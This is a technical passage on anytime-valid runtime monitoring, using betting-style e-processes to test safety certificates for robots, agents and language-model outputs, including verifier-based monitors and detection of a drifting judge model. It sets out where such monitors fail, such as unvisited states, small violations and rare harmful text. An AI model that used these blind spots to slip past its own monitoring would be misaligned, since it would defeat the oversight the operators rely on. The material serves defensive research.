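The method that Giacobbe and colleagues published in October 2026 treats the e-process as the wealth of a gambler who bets that the certificate is wrong. The wealth M starts at 1, and each step of the system is one round:

1. Before the step, the monitor chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1, using only past observations.
2. After the step, it calculates how far the change in V exceeded the average change that the certificate allows.
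3. It divides this excess by B, a limit on how negative the excess could have been, which it must know before the step. The result is a score W that is never below −1.
4. It multiplies the wealth by 1 + λW.
5. It raises an alarm if the wealth has reached 1/δ.

In symbols, with ℓ for the allowed average change,

W = (V(xₜ₊₁) − V(xₜ) − ℓ(xₜ)) / B
Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ · (1 + λW)

If the certificate's condition holds, the average score is at most zero, so the wealth cannot grow on average, whatever the stakes. The wealth also never becomes negative. Together, these facts guarantee the limit on false alarms even if the monitor chooses its stakes badly, which only delays the detection of a real violation.

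The paper's example is the climbing robot described earlier, which moves forward by 0.01 with probability 3/4 and otherwise slips back by 0.01. V is the robot's distance from the target, so it should fall by 0.005 per step on average. This certificate proves the robot eventually reaches the target. With B = 0.02, a forward step scores (−0.01 + 0.005)/0.02 = −1/4 and a slip scores (0.01 + 0.005)/0.02 = +3/4. The average score is zero if one step in four is a slip.

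One of their rules for the stake uses the sum S of past scores and the sum Q of their squares:

λ = S/(2Q), but at least 0 and at most 1/2

Suppose the robot reaches a steep section and slips on four of six steps. If the monitor starts there, puts all its wealth on this rule and weights all past scores equally, the wealth changes as follows:

| Step | Stake | Result | Wealth multiplied by | Wealth |
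|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | slip | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | forward | 0.875 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.40 | slip | 1.300 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 0.50 | slip | 1.375 | 1.56 |
| 5 | 0.50 | forward | 0.875 | 1.37 |
| 6 | 0.48 | slip | 1.362 | 1.86 |

If the certificate is valid, the probability of four or more slips in six steps is 3.8 per cent. A single test planned for the sixth step would therefore reject the certificate at the 5 per cent level, but the wealth is still far below 20. Even if the robot slipped on every step from then on, the alarm would take eight more steps. It takes longer because the test must remain valid whenever someone checks the wealth.

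The method also works for the agent near the edge. If the monitor divides each change in V(x) = 3⁻ˣ by 8/3 of V's present value, steps away from the edge score −1/4 and steps towards it score +3/4, as for the robot. On the slippery floor, the best fixed stake is 4/15, which multiplies the wealth by 1.2 after a step towards the edge and by 0.933 after a step away. The log of the wealth then grows by 0.0064 per step on average, and at that rate it reaches ln 20 after about 470 steps. A real monitor would take longer, because the best stake isn't known in advance.

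### How quickly the alarms came

The monitor's stake depends on its prediction of the next score. Giacobbe and colleagues compared three ways of making that prediction: weighting all past scores equally, favouring recent ones, and favouring those from nearby states. They set δ to 0.05 and ran each test 50 times.

On the robot's slope, the median delay was 588 steps with equal weights, 441 with the best setting that favoured recent scores, and 447 with the best that favoured nearby states. When a violation began late in a run, equal weights took 3,204 steps because thousands of earlier scores counted against the bet, while the best recent-score setting took 575. Nobody knows the best setting beforehand, but dividing the wealth equally among five settings took 668 steps.

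Favouring nearby states helped most when the certificate failed only in part of the state space. In a simulated heating system that had lost 8 per cent of its heating power, the certificate's condition failed at about a quarter of the steps but held on average over the run. The monitor that favoured nearby states detected all 50 cases, while the monitors that ignored location detected none. Detection took a median of 3,043 steps, or 732 when the loss was 12 per cent.

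Small violations can go unnoticed even if they never stop. When a controller lost 20 per cent of its feedback, all three monitors detected every case, with a median delay of 2,241 steps for equal weights. When it lost 5 per cent, every step violated the condition, but each monitor detected fewer than half of the cases. The delay grows roughly with the inverse square of the violation's size, so a violation a quarter as large takes about 16 times as long to detect. That would be about 36,000 steps, but the runs lasted at most 32,768.

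### Learned barrier functions

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to functions V that have been fitted to data but not proved valid. It compares an adaptive stake with a simpler monitor that raises an alarm when V reaches 1/δ times its starting value. The simpler monitor is also a betting strategy, with a fixed rule for the stake.

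In the example of the agent near the edge, the simpler monitor usually fails to detect the slippery floor. With δ = 0.05, it raises an alarm when V has risen 20-fold, which happens when the agent gets three steps closer to the edge, at x = 7. On the original floor, the agent gets there in one episode out of 27, within the permitted 5 per cent. On the slippery floor, it gets there in only 7.9 per cent of episodes. In the others, the agent moves away from the edge, V shrinks, and the monitor never raises an alarm, however long the episode lasts.

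Cao and colleagues tested the monitors in runs of 400 steps, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. For one invalid function, the adaptive monitor's alarm rate exceeded 5 per cent from 79 per cent of start states, compared with 24 per cent for the direct monitor. For another, the figures were 82 and 18 per cent, although the direct monitor did better from the most favourable start state.

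The alarm threshold can also change during an episode. A "patient" threshold starts high and falls to 1/δ, which avoids alarms over brief disturbances. An "impatient" one starts low and rises, which gives earlier alarms but weakens the guarantee. On a robot arm controlled by a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements, an impatient threshold rose from about 3.7 to 10 over 300 steps, and the bound on false alarms was 27 per cent instead of 10 per cent.

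The researchers then introduced faults, such as rotating the arm's commands by 90 degrees or pushing its hand. Without intervention, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 runs. When the alarm triggered a protective stop, it left in 19. It would have left in 40 with a constant threshold and in 65 with a patient one. Some of the remaining exits came within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to trigger an alarm.

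The guarantee covers one episode, so a 5 per cent limit allows about 50 false alarms in 1,000 episodes. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 1,000 episodes to 5 per cent, the operator can divide the limit by 1,000, which raises the threshold from 20 to 20,000. Since wealth grows exponentially during a steady violation, the higher threshold makes detection only about 3.3 times slower. The operator can instead carry the wealth over from one episode to the next, which also helps when single episodes are too short to provide enough evidence.

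### Models that allow a range

A monitor can also test the model of the environment instead of the certificate. A single estimated model is almost certainly slightly wrong, so such a test would eventually raise an alarm over a trivial difference. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether the true probabilities lie within stated ranges. A bet in this test is fair only if its expected payoff is at most one for every distribution within those ranges.

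In one example, an agent moves along a line, and the model gives each intended move a probability of success between 0.65 and 0.85. The monitor bets on moves to the right, multiplying its wealth by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a slip. The bet is fair because, under the model, the expected multiplier is at most 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995. If wind has raised the true probability to 0.95, the wealth reaches 20 after about 67 steps to the right. A bolder bet that multiplies wealth by 1/0.85 after a success has a higher expected payoff, but it loses everything at the first slip.

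What the monitor can observe matters as much as how it bets. The wind pushes the agent to the right, so moves to the right succeed with probability 0.95 and moves to the left with probability only 0.55. If the agent goes left and right equally often, the average success rate is (0.95 + 0.55)/2 = 0.75, the middle of the range. A monitor that receives only the predicted probability of each outcome, not its direction, can never detect this wind.

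When the agent mostly went left, such a monitor took about 1,200 steps to detect the wind. A monitor that learned separate probabilities for every position and action took about 2,100 steps, and one that used the agent's coordinates took about 350. An ideal monitor given the true probabilities would have needed about 130.

In a larger set of tests, Kurečka and colleagues looked at 210,221 runs in which an ideal monitor raised an alarm. Their method, which spreads its wealth over 300 simple betting rules, missed 5.0 per cent of these. The monitor based on predicted probabilities missed 15.8 per cent, and the one that learned each transition separately missed 21.5 per cent. In all 148 cases where the model was correct, every monitor kept its false-alarm rate below 5 per cent.

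Testing the model can raise alarms that are irrelevant to safety. If the agent near the edge began to step away with probability 0.90, a model that puts this probability between 0.70 and 0.80 would be wrong, but the agent would be safer. A monitor of V would correctly raise no alarm. But one model may support several certificates, and testing it covers all of them at once.

### Monitoring an answer as the model writes it

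No known function V gives a valid bound for a language model's text, so monitors usually rely on a verifier, a second model that scores the text so far. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) use a monitor that raises an alarm the first time this score falls below a fixed threshold. They set the threshold using labelled answers, so that it flags at most a chosen share of the safe ones. With a 5 per cent limit and 999 safe labelled answers, the threshold may flag at most 49 of them, since (49 + 1)/1,000 = 0.05.

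This method checks the score repeatedly without an e-process. The repeated checks don't cause extra false alarms because the calibration accounts for them by counting a labelled answer as flagged if its score ever falls below the threshold. But the guarantee assumes that new answers come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, so it can't be used to test that assumption.

Schirmer and colleagues compared the threshold with E-valuator, which uses an e-process. It estimates how much more likely the scores so far are for a bad answer than for a good one, and raises an alarm when this ratio is high enough. Because the ratio is estimated, the guarantee is approximate. On mathematics answers from the model Mistral-7B, one version exceeded its permitted false-alarm rates of 5 and 10 per cent.

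On these problems, the simple threshold flagged wrong answers about halfway through. E-valuator caught as many or more, but much later. With harmful text, the quality of the verifier mattered more than the choice of method. The monitors caught nearly all harmful answers in one data set using a verifier trained to judge unfinished text, but less than 80 per cent in another using a general-purpose safety model.

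The threshold can also be set to limit missed detections instead of false alarms, which E-valuator cannot do. Setting it this way requires labelled bad answers that resemble future ones, and a low limit on misses leads to many false alarms.

### A drifting system or a drifting judge

Many companies use a judge model to score their chatbot's answers and investigate when the average falls. The cause may be that the chatbot has become worse or that the judge's provider has changed the judge without telling anyone. Li tells these causes apart with a fixed set of 200 "anchor" answers that people have already scored. After every five new answers, the current judge scores one anchor again. Changes in the chatbot cannot affect the anchors, so a change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones suggests that the judge has changed.

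Li runs one e-process on the chatbot's scores and another on the anchors. If the anchor process raises an alarm first, or within a set number of answers after the chatbot process does, Li attributes the change to the judge. Otherwise, Li attributes it to the system. The wait is needed because a harsher judge also lowers the chatbot's scores, which may set off the chatbot alarm first.

In one test, the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. The anchors exposed the change in all 60 runs on one data set, after a median of 498 answers, and in 50 of 60 runs on another. There were no false alarms about the chatbot, but these were easy to avoid here because the new judge was more lenient and the first e-process detects only falling scores.

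Giving the same judge stricter instructions was a harder test. The method wrongly attributed the change to the chatbot in 29 of 120 runs with a waiting period of 50 answers, and in 10 with a waiting period of 300. With too few anchors, the method was nearly useless. With 50 anchors and one check per 20 answers, it gave the wrong verdict in 48 of 60 runs that simulated a change in the judge.

If the chatbot and the judge change together, the method gives the verdict "judge", so a company has to repair the judge and then examine the chatbot again. The method also misses some real declines. In one set of 60 runs with a worse chatbot and an unchanged judge, it attributed the change to the chatbot in 41, raised no alarm in 17 and attributed the change to the judge in 2.

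### What a monitor can miss

The e-process monitors' guarantees limit false alarms but not missed violations, so a long period without an alarm does not prove that a certificate still holds.

A monitor also gets data only from states the system visits. Suppose the floor is normal except at positions 1 to 3, where every step now goes towards the edge. The agent falls whenever it reaches x = 3, which happens in one episode out of 2,187, so its risk is 27 times the certified risk. In all other episodes the monitor records nothing unusual. When the agent reaches x = 3, it falls three steps later, and with the scores used above, those three steps can multiply the wealth by at most 1.75³, or about 5.4.

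When harmful text is rare, the only evidence that the risk has risen may be the harmful text itself. Suppose a chatbot has a certified risk of one in a million per answer, and an update raises it to one in 100,000. With a stake suited to the new rate, each harmful answer multiplies the wealth by 10, and each harmless one reduces it very slightly. The wealth reaches 20 after about 214,000 answers, of which about two are harmful. No choice of stakes can raise the alarm before the judge has recognised at least one harmful answer, so this kind of monitoring comes too late where a single failure would be a disaster.

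### After an alarm

An alarm is evidence against the certificate's assumptions, but it does not show that the system is dangerous. In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, 47 per cent of runs raised an alarm and none became unsafe. An alarm also does not provide a new bound on the risk. For the agent near the edge, it suggests that the probability of stepping away is below 0.75, but not by how much. If the probability is 0.74, the risk is still only one in 35,000, but if it is 0.50 or less, a fall is certain.

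The first response should be an action that the developer has chosen and tested beforehand. A robot arm can lock its joints, and a chatbot can stop writing and pass the conversation to a stronger verifier or a person. Any such fallback needs its own evidence of safety. New episodes should not start under the old certificate until somebody has found out which assumption failed. What the developer must repeat depends on the answer:

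| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The environment | Measure the new probabilities, check the condition on V in every relevant state and recalculate the bound |
| The policy or its sampling settings | Check the condition with the new action probabilities, or generate and judge a new sample of text |
| The prompts or start states | Test a new sample from the current distribution, unless the old bound covers every start |
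| The judge | Measure its miss rate against human labels again and relabel the stored answers |

The new estimates should come from fresh data. A monitor tends to raise its alarm just after an unusually bad run of observations, so estimates that include that run exaggerate the change. Fresh data are also needed after a repair. Cao and colleagues retrained one policy and its barrier function together, which reduced unsafe runs from 43 per cent to 0.04 per cent, and the monitor no longer raised alarms when runs began from the start states they tested. This is encouraging, but the new function still needs a proof or an independent test before it can serve as a certificate.

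The developer must also correct the record of the risk budget. If the floor became slippery at some unknown time before the alarm, each episode from x = 10 since then used about 12 times as much of the budget as was recorded. Unless other records show when the floor changed, the safe assumption is that it changed right after the last check that would have detected it.
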